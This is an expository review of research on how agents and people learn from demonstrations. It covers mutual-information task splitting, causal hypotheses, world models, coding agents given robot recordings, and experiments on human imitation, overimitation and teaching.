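ADA measures attention by mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a feature of the state F and the person's action A, it is

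I(F; A) = Σ p(f, a) log [ p(f, a) / (p(f) p(a)) ]

Suppose a taxi driver has to collect a passenger and then drive to a destination, and is equally likely to turn left or right. Before the pickup, the driver always turns towards the passenger, so knowing which side the passenger is on removes all uncertainty about the turn. The mutual information between the passenger's location and the turn is therefore one bit. The destination doesn't affect the turn yet, so its mutual information with the turn is zero. After the pickup, the two values swap.

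For each possible boundary, ADA lists the mutual information of every feature on either side, scales both lists to unit length and calculates the distance between them. The lists are (1, 0) before the pickup and (0, 1) after it, so the distance is √2, the largest possible. The distance is zero if the boundary makes no difference to what the driver attends to. ADA splits the task at the boundary with the largest distance and ignores the features that are irrelevant on each side. The designer has to supply the candidate boundaries, which Cobo and colleagues acknowledge is a form of knowledge about the task.

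Cobo and colleagues tested ADA on games in which a panda runs around a sphere and collects coloured balls. In one game, the panda had to collect three balls in a fixed order. A decision tree trained to imitate a person from 400 recorded episodes, about two hours of play, finished the game in under 1% of attempts. They report that ADA finished it every time, in 336 steps on average compared with 311 for the person. Further training by reinforcement learning reduced ADA's average to 267 steps and removed occasional wrong moves it had learned from the recordings.

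ADA is less able to correct players' habits. The players nearly always turned to face a ball and ran forward, so ADA kept the angle to the next ball and discarded the distance. The trained agent therefore can't distinguish a ball just behind it, which it could reach by backing up, from one far behind it. More practice wouldn't help, because the agent no longer receives the distance. This did little harm in the panda games, where backing up was seldom worthwhile, but if a person habitually overlooked something important, ADA could discard it.

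### The Taxi comparison

Cobo and colleagues had named Taxi, a standard test task with a pickup and a delivery, as a suitable case for ADA. In Torrey's experiments, ADA found the correct split in 72 of 100 trials, using 12 demonstrations on average. Each causal agent had one demonstration and converged in about 2% of the time the ADA agents took.

We would expect this difference in the number of demonstrations from how the two methods work. ADA needs many recorded choices to estimate probabilities, and with too few, its estimates make irrelevant features look relevant. A causal agent needs to see each important event only once, if it can rule out coincidences later.

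The difference in learning time is much weaker evidence for causal reasoning. Torrey describes it as "mainly attributable" to reward shaping, because the causal agents added a reward for approaching each objective. Agents with ADA's subtasks and similar distance rewards might have removed most of the difference. But an agent can add a reward for approaching the passenger only if it has identified the passenger as the current objective. RfD identifies the objective from its causal hypotheses, while ADA finds which features matter and doesn't identify an objective. The causal knowledge may therefore have been necessary for the faster learning without directly accounting for much of it.

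Torrey also supplied the objects, events and regions. If a designer describes ten events, there are 90 possible hypotheses that one causes another, and a demonstration may narrow these to two or three. But the designer has already taken the much larger step of reducing a stream of images to ten events. A designer who can describe a passenger, a pickup and a delivery could also specify that the pickup has to come first. Measuring what the demonstration contributed would require comparing RfD with agents that had the same descriptions and distance rewards but no demonstration.

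Torrey found RfD effective in three other sparse-reward tasks: Courier, Ms. Pacman and the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. In the Montezuma room, the agents succeeded in about 90% of attempts after 25 million actions. The plan for this room is short, so most of those actions presumably went into learning to jump, climb and avoid the skull. Causal knowledge can reduce the search for what to do next, but an agent may still need a lot of practice to carry out each step.

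### Choosing between explanations

A perfect demonstration can support several explanations. In *Learning from Ambiguous Demonstrations with Self-Explanation Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Zha, Guan and Kambhampati (2024) give the example of a person using a robot arm to push a block into a yellow area on one side of a table and a ring into a blue area on the other. The person may care about the colours or about the sides. An agent that picks the wrong explanation will fail when the coloured areas swap sides.

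The SERLfD method starts from a list of statements that are either true or false in each state, such as "the block is in the yellow area" or "the block is in area 2". Experts write the list and supply a program that checks each statement. A neural network learns to weight the statements by how relevant they are to success. It trains on a collection of successful attempts and a collection of failed ones. The demonstrations start in the successful collection, and the agent's own attempts go into one or the other as it practises.

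The weights, which Zha and colleagues call self-explanations, help the agent in two ways. They become part of its description of the state, and they also provide a shaping reward. Each statement counts as 1 if true and −1 if false, and the potential is

h = u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + …

where p is the value of a statement and u is its weight. The agent receives the environment's reward plus the change in h. Suppose that "the block is in the yellow area" has a weight of 0.5, "the block is in area 2" has a weight of 0.1, and the other weights are zero. If area 2 is blue in this episode, pushing the block there brings a reward of 0.2. Pushing it into the yellow area brings 1.0, because the more heavily weighted statement changes from −1 to 1.

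The shaping theorem's guarantee doesn't fully apply here, because the change in h matches the theorem's formula only if the discount factor is 1, and the weights also change during training. But the environment's reward still marks success and determines which collection each attempt joins, so a wrong explanation can lose its weight as failures accumulate.

In simulated robot tasks with 8 to 16 recordings each, self-explanations generally made two standard learning algorithms more stable and raised their scores sooner. Including the weights in the state seemed to matter more than the shaping reward. In the simplest task, where the colours never changed places, one of the algorithms did nearly as well without self-explanations. Zha and colleagues ran each method only three times.

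The learned weights mostly favoured colour over position, as they should have. In one example, an agent gave more weight to the ring's position than to its colour, but only after the block was in place. By then only one area was free, so both explanations led to the same action.

The 15 recordings in this task were less ambiguous together than any single one, because the colours could swap between episodes. If the swaps were random, the chance that all 15 had the same arrangement was about 1 in 16,000. The full set therefore almost certainly showed that colour was what mattered, and the agent had to work this out from the recordings.

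A Pac-Man task came closer to testing a habit. The agent had to eat a power pellet, which lets it eat ghosts for a limited time, and then catch every ghost before the time ran out. In the five recordings, the player rushed to eat the pellet when a ghost happened to be nearby. A learner could conclude that it should always eat the pellet immediately, although it is usually better to wait for a ghost to approach. Agents with self-explanations did best here too. However, the experts' list had only two statements, that a ghost was nearby and that Pac-Man had eaten the pellet, so it already pointed towards the right explanation.

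### Learning how the environment changes

Some methods use recordings to train a world model, a program that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action, so they don't need hand-written descriptions of objects and events. A world model is closer to Schaal's model of a swinging pole than to the hypotheses in RfD.

Staley, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Centric Human Demonstrations Train World Models*, added human play to the training data of Dreamer. This algorithm learns a world model from images and trains its policy on imagined attempts inside that model, never directly on the person's actions. In the main test, PinPad5, the agent had to step on five coloured pads in the right order and received no reward for a partial sequence.

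With 9 to 18 minutes of expert play, the agent reached half of the maximum reward after about 60,000 steps on average, compared with about 400,000 for Dreamer alone. The agent reached that level in every run, and Dreamer in three out of ten. A policy cloned from 6,000 recorded actions of the same kind predicted the person's move correctly 65% of the time on held-out data but never earned a reward. In a maze task that depends on memory, the recordings cut the number of steps needed by a factor of about four.

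The source of this improvement is uncertain, but Staley and colleagues offer one possible explanation. Dreamer starts each imagined attempt from a state in its stored data, and human recordings add many states on the way to the reward. The agent therefore gets some of the benefit of starting from recorded states without having to reset the real environment. They also argue that the method should tolerate imperfect demonstrations, because the world model can learn what an action does even if the action was a mistake. This is a plausible advantage over copying, but the only demonstrators were the researchers, who were experts at both tasks.

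*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used a demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge, under 1,000 frames long, that was designed to show how the game works without earning a reward. A language model read short stretches of the recording and wrote hundreds of small programs, each with one rule. One rule might be that touching a skull kills the player, and another that pressing left on a platform moves the player left.

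The system combines the rules by multiplying their predictions, with each rule's prediction raised to the power of its weight:

p(next state) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × …

Suppose one rule with a weight of 1 gives a 90% chance that the player moves left and a 10% chance of moving right. A second rule with a weight of 0.5 gives 20% and 80%. The products are 0.9 × √0.2 = 0.40 for left and 0.1 × √0.8 = 0.09 for right, so the combined chance of moving left is 82%. The system fits the weights to the recording and deletes rules whose weights are too low. As the agent plays, the system writes new rules and refits the weights. This serves much the same purpose as adding and rejecting hypotheses in RfD, but a rule can lose influence gradually.

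The agent collected the key, which earns 100 points, after at most 3,000 steps of its own play. PPO, the standard algorithm from the moon-landing example, scored nothing after 20 million steps. The agent also reached the key in a rearranged level with extra skulls and ladders, for which it had no new demonstration. Another system, which put everything into one program, started from the same kind of demonstration but scored zero on both levels. A language model that chose the actions directly also scored zero on both levels, so the agent's success is unlikely to come only from what language models already know about a famous game.

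Of these experiments, this one best supports Torrey's claim that a poor demonstration can still teach causes. A cloned policy would have learned to fail, and a reward model trained on elapsed time would have treated the end of a failed attempt as progress. But the demonstration was poor only in its score, because the researchers had made it to show the important mechanics, whereas a confused beginner might never touch a ladder.

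The comparison with PPO also overstates the saving. The planner was given the reward function, and the researchers had adjusted the object detector by hand for each game. Planning succeeded in only five of nine tries on the original level and four of nine on the rearranged one. Reaching the key is only part of what Torrey's agents had to do, so their 25 million actions are not directly comparable with these 3,000 steps.

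### Demonstrations as notes for a programmer

More recent systems give the recording to a coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and repairs programs. The agent can work out which objects and events matter itself. *ReSkill* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of giving such an agent one demonstration, on four simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The agent used the demonstration to work out the order of the stages, where to place the objects and how high to release them. The finished robot program did not use the recording.

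For each task, the researchers started one version of the program with a demonstration and two without. The table compares the version with a demonstration to the better of the other two. Times are in hours from the start of development.

| Task | First success, with demonstration | First success, without | First success on all eight practice layouts, with | Same, without | Best test result, with | Same, without |
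|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a tower | 0.7 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 7/8 | 6/8 |
| Sort objects | 1.5 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 6.5 | 8/8 | 7/8 |
| Stack blocks | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 7/8 | 8/8 |
| Stack bowls | 2.9 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 7/8 | 8/8 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that a demonstration helps the program reach its first success sooner on tasks with several stages. In the tower task, for example, the demonstration showed that the pillars go up before the long board. The two stacking tasks involved less learning about the order of steps, and the demonstration did not speed up learning there. Even in the tower task, the early advantage had disappeared by the time the program could handle all eight practice layouts.

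With only one demonstration-assisted version per task, chance could explain much of this pattern. If demonstrations made no difference and all three versions were equally likely to succeed first, the assisted one would win at least two of the four tasks 41% of the time. The size of the gap on the tower task is stronger evidence than the number of wins.

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Encore*. For each demonstration, their coding agent received keyframes, the full record of movements, and the times when the gripper opened or closed, but no explanation of what any of it meant. It could try its program on 15 practice layouts but never saw the success signal. The researchers made two versions of each of 30 simulated tasks, one with the objects moved and one with the instruction rewritten, for a total of 60 cases. They compared agents that had three demonstrations with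 agents that had none.

Demonstrations greatly improved the agent's first attempt. When the objects had moved, its first program succeeded at least once in 11 of 30 cases, compared with none without demonstrations. When the instruction had changed, the first program succeeded at least once in 18 of 30 cases, compared with one without demonstrations. No demonstration showed the task in the changed instruction, so the agent had to combine parts of two demonstrated tasks. Its success suggests that it had learned something more general from the demonstrations than a list of movements.

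The final programs differed much less. They succeeded in 96.3% of 3,000 test episodes with three demonstrations, 93.0% with one, and 94.9% with none. Demonstrations reduced the number of attempts but hardly changed the development time, partly because the agent spent time studying the recordings. Development took an average of 0.51 hours per case with demonstrations and 0.55 without. These results are consistent with those of the ReSkill test and make its main conclusion more credible.

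In one experiment, a robot was told to open the bottom drawer of a cabinet, but the recorded demonstrations showed a person opening the middle one. Without the demonstrations, the agent wrote 33 versions of its program, never found a grip that worked on the bottom handle, and concluded that the task was impossible. With them, it noticed that the person pulled downwards as well as outwards. It applied the same pull to the bottom drawer and succeeded in all 50 test episodes.

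In the other case, the agent with demonstrations could not find a secure grip on a plate and stopped after 11 versions, with no successes in 50 episodes. The agent without them kept searching for 23 versions and succeeded in all 50. Either case alone shifts the total by 50 episodes, more than the overall advantage of 43 for the agents with demonstrations.

### Knowing the goal and knowing the method

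Kang and colleagues also used tasks whose instructions left out what the robot should achieve, such as "Build a tower using the wooden blocks and wooden boards". On one group of these tasks, agents given three demonstrations succeeded in 95 of 450 test episodes, and those given none never succeeded. All 95 successes came from four tasks in which the agents without demonstrations could handle the objects but lacked information about what to build.

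The effect is large, but it mostly supports the reward reading. The recordings supplied the goal, which the agent couldn't learn from the environment because the researchers hid the success signal. In a sparse-reward task, the agent would receive that signal when it built the right tower, although building it by chance might take a very long time.

To separate the goal from the method, the researchers gave some agents only the images from the demonstrations, without the measurements of the robot's movements. For pressing buttons in a numbered order, the images worked as well as the full recordings. For stacking three blocks, agents succeeded in 43 of 50 episodes with the full recordings, ten with no demonstration, and none with only the images. The agent with only images had spent all its practice trying to reconstruct the grip it saw. Every agent failed, with or without demonstrations, at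 six tasks that required very precise contact, such as inserting a key or plugging in a charger.

An agent could also copy a habit from the full recordings. In a game of tic-tac-toe, the demonstrators paused between turns. The agent with the full recordings kept the pauses in its program, ran out of time and succeeded in only 5 of 50 episodes. The agent with only the images, which did not record the pauses, succeeded in 21.

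## Experiments on how people learn from and give demonstrations

Researchers have studied what people learn from demonstrations and what they convey when giving them. People sometimes copy actions that seem irrelevant, much like an agent that copies the pauses in a game of tic-tac-toe. Children will tap a box twice before opening it because an adult did, even when they think the tapping is silly. This bears on Torrey's claim that human learners treat demonstrations mainly as a source of causal knowledge, which is part of the case for building agents that do the same.

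### A demonstration as a small reward

*The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020) compared three accounts of how another person's choice affects a learner. Participants repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols, each of which won or lost a point. The better symbol won 70% of the time and the worse one 30% in the first experiment (24 people), and 60% and 40% in the second (44 people). On some trials, participants made their own choice and saw the result. On other trials, they saw which symbol another player chose but not whether it won. They believed the other player was a fellow participant, but a computer made that player's choices.

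The three accounts are:

- Decision biasing: the learner becomes more likely to make the same choice next time, but the learner's estimate of what each symbol is worth stays the same.
- Model-based imitation: the learner works out how much the demonstrator values each symbol, which is a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning, and leans towards the demonstrator's favourite.
- Value shaping: the learner treats the observed choice as if it had won a point.

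Value shaping uses the update

Q(d) ← Q(d) + α [1 − Q(d)]

where d is the symbol the demonstrator chose and α is the learner's imitation rate. Suppose both symbols start at 0 and α is 0.2. One observed choice raises the symbol's value to 0.2, and a second raises it to 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.36. Now the learner tries the symbol and loses a point. If the learning rate for the learner's own results is 0.4, the value falls to 0.36 + 0.4 × (−1 − 0.36) = −0.18, so one loss outweighs two demonstrations. In all three of their experiments, Najar and colleagues found that people gave more weight to their own results than to the demonstrator's choices.

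To separate the accounts, the experiments sometimes gave participants several choices of their own in a row after a demonstration. If a demonstration biased only the next choice, participants should have copied it less on the second choice than on the first. They did not, which rules out decision biasing. The other two accounts both predict a lasting influence, but value shaping predicted participants' choices better.

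Those two accounts differ little in this task, because copying a symbol and inferring that the demonstrator prefers it favour the same choice. Najar and colleagues also accept that a task with one-step decisions cannot show whether a demonstration acts as an extra reward, a change in values or a lasting change in the policy. These can have different effects in a long task, because an extra reward for every copied step could lead an agent into a loop.

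### Recognising a bad demonstrator

The skilled demonstrator in these experiments chose the better symbol 80% of the time, and the unskilled demonstrator chose it 20% of the time. The researchers avoided a demonstrator who was right half the time because they would have kept switching. The unskilled demonstrator was therefore consistently wrong, like the person who makes a mistake at junction 12.

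Value shaping best described people who watched the skilled demonstrator. A model in which people learn only from their own results best described those who watched the unskilled one, although the demonstrations still influenced them somewhat. In the second experiment, people chose the better symbol 5 percentage points more often with a skilled demonstrator than they did alone, and 4 points less often with an unskilled one.

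Instead of ignoring a demonstrator who is wrong 80% of the time, a learner could do the opposite and be right 80% of the time. Some participants may have done this. When Najar and colleagues allowed the imitation rate to be negative, value shaping overtook the no-imitation model for the unskilled group in the second experiment.

Since participants never saw the demonstrator's results, they needed another way to judge skill. Najar and colleagues propose that people trust a demonstrator who agrees with them:

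α ← α + m (τ − α)

Here τ is 1 if the demonstrator chooses the symbol the learner currently values most and 0 otherwise, and m sets how quickly trust changes. With m = 0.1, two agreements raise the imitation rate from 0 to 0.1 and then 0.19, and a disagreement lowers it to 0.171. In both experiments, this model explained choices better than one with a fixed imitation rate.

The rule works only if the learner already has some rewards to judge by. In the corridor, every turn has a value of zero at first, so both turns at a junction are tied for best, and the rule counts a tie as agreement. An agent using the rule would start to trust the person who errs at junction 12. The first recording would raise the value of the wrong turn, and every later recording would then appear to confirm it.

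People also struggle to notice less extreme incompetence. The third experiment used data from 302 people whose demonstrators were two earlier participants, one right about 84% of the time and the other about 60%. People who had seen the demonstrators' scores on an intelligence test, which were 28 and 15 out of 30, copied the better demonstrator more, but those who had to judge from the choices alone copied both about equally.

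### Copying a choice or inferring a goal

Charpentier, Iigaya and O’Doherty designed a task in which copying and goal inference lead to different choices (*Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, 2019). Participants watched a player choose between three slot machines, one of which was unavailable on each trial. The machines paid out green, red or blue tokens. Only one colour was valuable at a time, and it changed without warning. Only the player knew which colour was valuable.

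Suppose the machines have these odds:

| Machine | Green | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| B | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 75% |

The player chooses A when C is unavailable. Green must be the valuable colour, because the player would have done better to choose B if red or blue were valuable. On the next trial, A is unavailable. A participant who has inferred the goal chooses C, which produces green four times as often as B. A participant who copies chooses whichever of B and C the player has picked more often recently, which could be B.

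Two groups of 30 people used both copying and goal inference. Charpentier and colleagues favoured a model that shifts between the two strategies according to how reliable each currently is. It predicted 76.5% of choices in the first group and 74.9% in the second when tested on people whose data were not used to fit it. The best copying model predicted about 71% in each group, and the best goal-inference model about 68%.

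People relied more on goal inference when the valuable colour changed often, which made past choices a poor guide, and when each machine clearly favoured one colour. They relied more on copying when the valuable colour was stable and the machines' odds were harder to tell apart. In the first group, the model's estimated probability that a person was using goal inference rose moderately, from 47% in the conditions that favoured copying to 60% in those that favoured inference. The rise was similar in the second group, from 43% to 55%.

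These people knew that the player was fully informed and always chose well, so the study does not show how they would handle a mistaken demonstrator. Inferring the player's goal was also useful in this study, because the colours on the machines showed how the goal would apply to a new choice. The abstract symbols in the value-shaping experiments did not provide this information. Najar and colleagues suggest that the results also differ because people infer goals when demonstrations are their only source of information and rely on them less when they also receive their own rewards. If so, a person facing a sparse-reward task might begin by inferring goals.

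### Learning from someone with different rewards

In these studies, the demonstrator and the learner valued the same things. In *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues (2024) tested people whose rewards were similar but not identical. In groups of four, participants searched a grid for salt, with 14 clicks each, and saw one another's choices and results. Each person was looking for a different salt. The maps of the four salts had a correlation of about 0.6, so a rich area for one person was usually good for the others, but the best square differed.

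People searched closer to someone else's last choice when it had earned a high reward. As that reward rose, they became more likely to choose the same square, but the increase was about twice as large for neighboring squares. Simple copying does not explain this. The best model treats another person's result as ordinary evidence with extra noise.

For example, suppose a learner's uncertainty about a square has a variance of 1. If the learner's own samples are exact, one sample moves the estimate all the way to the value found. If another person's result has a noise variance of 3, it moves the estimate 1/(1 + 3), or a quarter, of the way to that result. When Witt and colleagues lowered the correlation between the maps to 0.1, the best model ignored other people. At a correlation of 0.6, participants discounted others' results more than they should have, and participants who made more use of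 those results earned more.

People can therefore learn from someone whose goals differ from their own, at least when they can see how well each choice turned out. But a recording of a long task often shows only whether the whole attempt succeeded.

All of these experiments used short choice tasks, and none included anything like a key that unlocks a door. They show that people adapt their use of demonstrations to the situation, but they can't show whether people look for causes.

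### Children who copy useless actions

Torrey's claim fits some evidence that infants do more than replay what they see. *The direct perception hypothesis*, a paper on imitation and the perception of intentions, describes experiments in which 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something, then completed the action themselves. In other experiments, 14-month-olds were more likely to reach the adult's result in their own way when the reason for the adult's movement was clear.

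Slightly older children can seem much less selective about what they copy. In an experiment by Horner and Whiten, chimpanzees skipped the unnecessary steps in a demonstration when they could see what caused what, while children aged three and four copied those steps anyway. Psychologists call copying visibly unnecessary actions overimitation. Subiaul (2016), in *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, reports a similar pattern across studies, with apes tending to reach a demonstrated goal by their own means while children copy the means accurately.

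One explanation is that children wrongly believe the extra action is necessary. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014) tested this with 94 children aged five to eight, using simple objects that left little to misunderstand. In one task, an adult unclipped a box, tapped the top twice with a finger, removed the lid and took out a toy duck. The experimenter then asked the child to get the duck out as quickly as possible.

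All the children achieved the goal of every task, but 62% copied at least one useless action. Those who watched a live demonstration copied an average of 2.9 of the five useless actions, compared with 1.2 for those who watched a video. Older children copied more than younger ones. Afterwards, the children rated each action from sensible to silly. Those who had copied a useless action tended to rate it as sillier than did those who had left it out, although the difference was barely statistically significant.

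Marsh and colleagues favour social explanations for these results, such as a wish to be like the adult or a belief that the adult's way is the proper one. A mistaken belief about causes doesn't explain these results well. In an earlier study by Kenward and colleagues, which Marsh and colleagues describe, only 10% of the five-year-olds who went on to copy an unnecessary action gave a causal reason for it. Marsh and colleagues accept that causal mistakes may matter more in children under five.

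Copying can also be a sensible precaution when the purpose of an action is unclear. Suppose the tap takes one second, there is a 5% chance that the box won't open without it, and a failed attempt wastes a minute. Skipping the tap then wastes three seconds on average, which is longer than the tap takes. A learner can copy everything at first and drop the useless steps later. Precaution is a weaker explanation for copying in Marsh and colleagues' tasks, where the children could see how the objects worked.

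Adults may overimitate much less in some situations. In *The role of parietal cortex in overimitation*, participants watched movements that were either fairly straight or needlessly curved. Their movements were more curved after they watched the curved ones, but only by about 6% of the difference between the demonstrations.

A weaker version of Torrey's claim is consistent with this evidence. The children knew how to get the duck out, so copying the tap doesn't mean they failed to understand the task. But they also took something from the demonstration that a causal plan would leave out. A robot has no need to fit in, so the social reasons for copying a useless tap don't apply to it, but the precautionary reason does.

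### Feedback used as guidance

People also teach in ways that learning algorithms are not designed for. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie learned by Q-learning in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. The trainers could not give instructions or demonstrations. They could only send rewards between −1 and 1, for the overall situation or for a particular object.

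The instructions described these rewards as feedback, but many trainers used them to suggest what Sophie should do next. The clearest evidence is that 15 of the 18 trainers gave a reward for an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Sophie had not yet done anything useful with the object, so the reward made sense only as a hint to pick it up.

Q-learning cannot recognise the hint and treats it as a reward for Sophie's last action. Suppose Sophie turns to face the shelf and the trainer then gives the bowl a reward of 1, meaning "take this". With the experiment's learning rate of 0.3 and all values starting at zero, the value of turning to the shelf rises to 0.3, while the value of picking up the bowl stays at zero. If the trainer kept doing this, Sophie could learn to turn away from the shelf and back again.

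On average, nearly 70% of the rewards were positive, and most trainers gave more positive rewards than negative ones even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some trainers believed that the robot would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may also have felt that negative feedback had no effect, because Sophie did not visibly react to it. Standard reinforcement learning makes no allowance for encouragement, so a reward for trying can raise the value of a useless action.

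Trainers also adapted to the robot. They gave feedback more often as they saw it improve, and many stopped sending rewards for particular objects once they noticed that these rewards had no special effect. Despite the mismatch, 17 of the 18 trainers succeeded in teaching the task. Still, the mismatch means that an algorithm shouldn't assume that a person's reward describes what the agent has just done.

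### Showing and doing

A demonstration can also contain hints. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) found in two experiments that people behave differently when teaching a task than when simply doing it.

In one of these experiments, 60 people moved around a grid with a goal worth 10 points. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group played only for their own points. The other group acted as teachers. They knew that a learner would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. The teachers were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles more than once.

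A loop like this is informative, even though it looks like indecision. Suppose an agent thinks an orange tile is equally likely to be safe or to cost 2 points, and a person can cross it or take a route around it that is equally good if the tile is safe. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the person crosses a safe tile 50% of the time and a costly one 12% of the time. One crossing makes the agent 81% confident that orange is safe. If the person turns round and crosses again, the agent becomes 95% confident.

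The agent in this example assumes the person is just doing the task, but it still learns more from the extra crossing. Ho and colleagues found that standard inverse reinforcement learning also benefits when people give demonstrations meant to teach. Behaviour cloning may not, because a policy that copies the teacher will also copy the loop. A teacher can therefore make a recording more useful for inferring the reward but less useful as behaviour to copy.

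### The cost of assuming the wrong intention

An agent that treats a demonstrator as a teacher can infer more, but it can also be wrong. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass. Someone who is just walking to a goal uses the grass half the time if it is allowed and never if it is forbidden. Someone who is teaching always uses the grass when it is allowed, to show the robot that it is.

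Suppose the robot initially considers both possibilities equally likely, and the person stays on the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is just walking becomes two-thirds confident that the grass is forbidden. A robot that assumes the person is teaching becomes certain of it, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person wasn't teaching and happened to prefer the pavement that day, the second robot is wrongly certain that the grass is forbidden.

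Milli and Dragan prove that, when the human and robot share the same goal, the four combinations always rank in this order, with ties possible:

1. The human teaches, and the robot assumes teaching.
2. The human teaches, and the robot assumes ordinary behaviour.
3. The human behaves ordinarily, and the robot assumes so.
4. The human behaves ordinarily, and the robot assumes teaching.

The proof has three steps. The first combination is at least as good as the second because the robot responds as well as possible to a teacher. The second is at least as good as the third because teaching improves on ordinary behaviour when the robot interprets what it sees literally. The third is at least as good as the fourth because the literal robot responds as well as possible to ordinary behaviour. So the worst mistake is for the robot to interpret ordinary behaviour as teaching.

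Milli and Dragan then tested both kinds of robot on the recordings from the coloured grid. The robot that took people literally did better when they were simply doing the task, as expected. It also did slightly better when they were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that people vary, and the teaching model was a better fit than the ordinary model for only 70% of those trying to teach. In simulations with that mixture of people, accuracy fell to 90% for the robot that interpreted demonstrations as teaching, but hardly changed for the literal robot.

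This variation can't be the whole explanation, since a robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways. A mixture of the two models predicted people's movements much better, but giving it to the robot did not help either.

A small example from the same paper shows why a model that predicts choices better may not be better at inferring goals. Nine people have one of two goals and choose between three routes. Each outer route reveals the goal, but three people take the middle route, one with the first goal and two with the second. One model predicts the nine choices better overall but implies that the middle route gives no information about the goal. Another predicts them less well but correctly makes the second goal twice as likely for anyone on the middle route, so it is better for inferring goals. Shah and colleagues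 found something similar when their learned planner predicted people's actions well but inferred useless rewards.

### Recordings by people and by machines

Many tests of learning algorithms use recordings made by programs because they are easy to produce. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared these with human recordings on a set of robot tasks called robomimic. One experienced person recorded 200 demonstrations per task, and six people of varying skill recorded 50 each. The machine recordings came from a reinforcement learning agent at different stages of training, so they mixed good and poor behaviour.

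The table shows success rates for putting a can into a bin and placing a square nut on a rod. The learners trained on the recordings without practicing the tasks themselves. The offline reinforcement learning algorithm, BCQ, also used a reward that marked task completion. The better and worse groups each have two operators.

| Task and recordings | Cloning | Cloning with memory | Offline reinforcement learning |
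|---|---|---|---|
| Can, machine | 64.7% | 68.7% | 75.3% |
| Can, one skilled person | 95.3% | 100% | 88.7% |
| Can, six people | 86.0% | 100% | 62.7% |
| Square, one skilled person | 78.7% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Square, six people | 52.7% | 78.0% | 14.0% |
| Square, better operators | 58.7% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| Square, worse operators | 22.0% | 39.3% | 5.3% |
| Square, better and worse together | 46.7% | 73.3% | 15.3% |

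Of the methods compared on the can task, offline reinforcement learning did best with the machine recordings and worst with the human ones, so an algorithm that handles a program's mistakes well may still handle human mistakes badly. Success rates were higher with the human recordings, but this doesn't show that people make better demonstrators than programs, because the machine recordings deliberately included poor policies.

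Mandlekar and colleagues point out that people's next action can depend on what they have just done as well as on what is in front of them. Suppose a person pauses above the can to check the gripper and then reaches down. The demonstration pairs the same position with two different actions, and a policy needs memory to learn that the reach follows the pause.

Memory also changed the effect of adding poor recordings. When the researchers added the worse operators' recordings of the nut task to those of the better operators, success fell by 12 percentage points for plain cloning but rose by about 7 for cloning with memory. The size of that rise is uncertain because there were only three training runs. Still, the result suggests that what counts as noise in a recording depends partly on what the learner can represent.

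In a separate test, each starting position of the can task had one successful and one failed human recording. The completion reward should have helped offline reinforcement learning tell them apart, but agents trained this way succeeded in only 44.7% of attempts, compared with 64.0% for plain cloning. These results apply to learning without practice, where an agent can't correct a wrong value estimate by trying the action. Researchers still use the six operators' recordings for this kind of test, as in *RoMAN-Flow* (2026).

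### Letting the agent ask

Someone who performs a task well may still choose poor examples for teaching it. Hou and Eiben (2024), in *Give Me an Example Like This*, let the agent request demonstrations instead. Their method, EARLY, measures how wrong the agent's value estimates were during each practice attempt:

u = average of | r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) |

If the latest attempt has a high u compared with other recent ones, the agent asks for a demonstration from the starting position where u was highest.

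In a pilot study, 18 people used a joystick to guide a simulated agent to a fixed goal. Each tried three methods: giving 60 demonstrations from starting positions they chose, giving 60 demonstrations that EARLY requested, and taking over for short stretches whenever the agent was uncertain. With EARLY, the agent needed on average 42% fewer practice steps to converge than when people chose the starting positions, and 22% fewer than with short takeovers. EARLY also took less than half as much of people's time as choosing the starting positions, and they rated it less mentally demanding.

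When participants chose the starting positions themselves, they disagreed about which demonstrations would help. Nine spread the positions evenly, two picked them at random, and three began evenly and then switched to random ones. Four looked for critical positions, such as those with several equally good paths to the goal. All the participants had some experience with machine learning, so people without it might find it even harder to guess what an agent needs.

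EARLY used a newer learning algorithm than the method in which people chose the starting positions, so better demonstrations may account for only part of the 42% difference in learning speed. The savings in human time do not have this problem.

EARLY may also be less useful when rewards are very sparse. In this task, the agent lost 1 point per step and 1,000 for a collision, so it could measure errors in its value estimates from the start. In the corridor, it would measure no error in any failed attempt, so it would have no basis for choosing which demonstration to request.

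### A mistake or a message

A demonstrator who wanders to the far wall before fetching the key may be careless or may be trying to show something. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that when the teacher and learner both understand that an action is a demonstration, each pause, repetition or exaggeration can carry a special meaning. That shared understanding is hard to establish with a robot, which may not perceive what the teacher perceives. In the teaching game in *Show or Tell?* (2020), demonstrations were less affected than language by such differences in perception, but they were also less likely to convey nuance.

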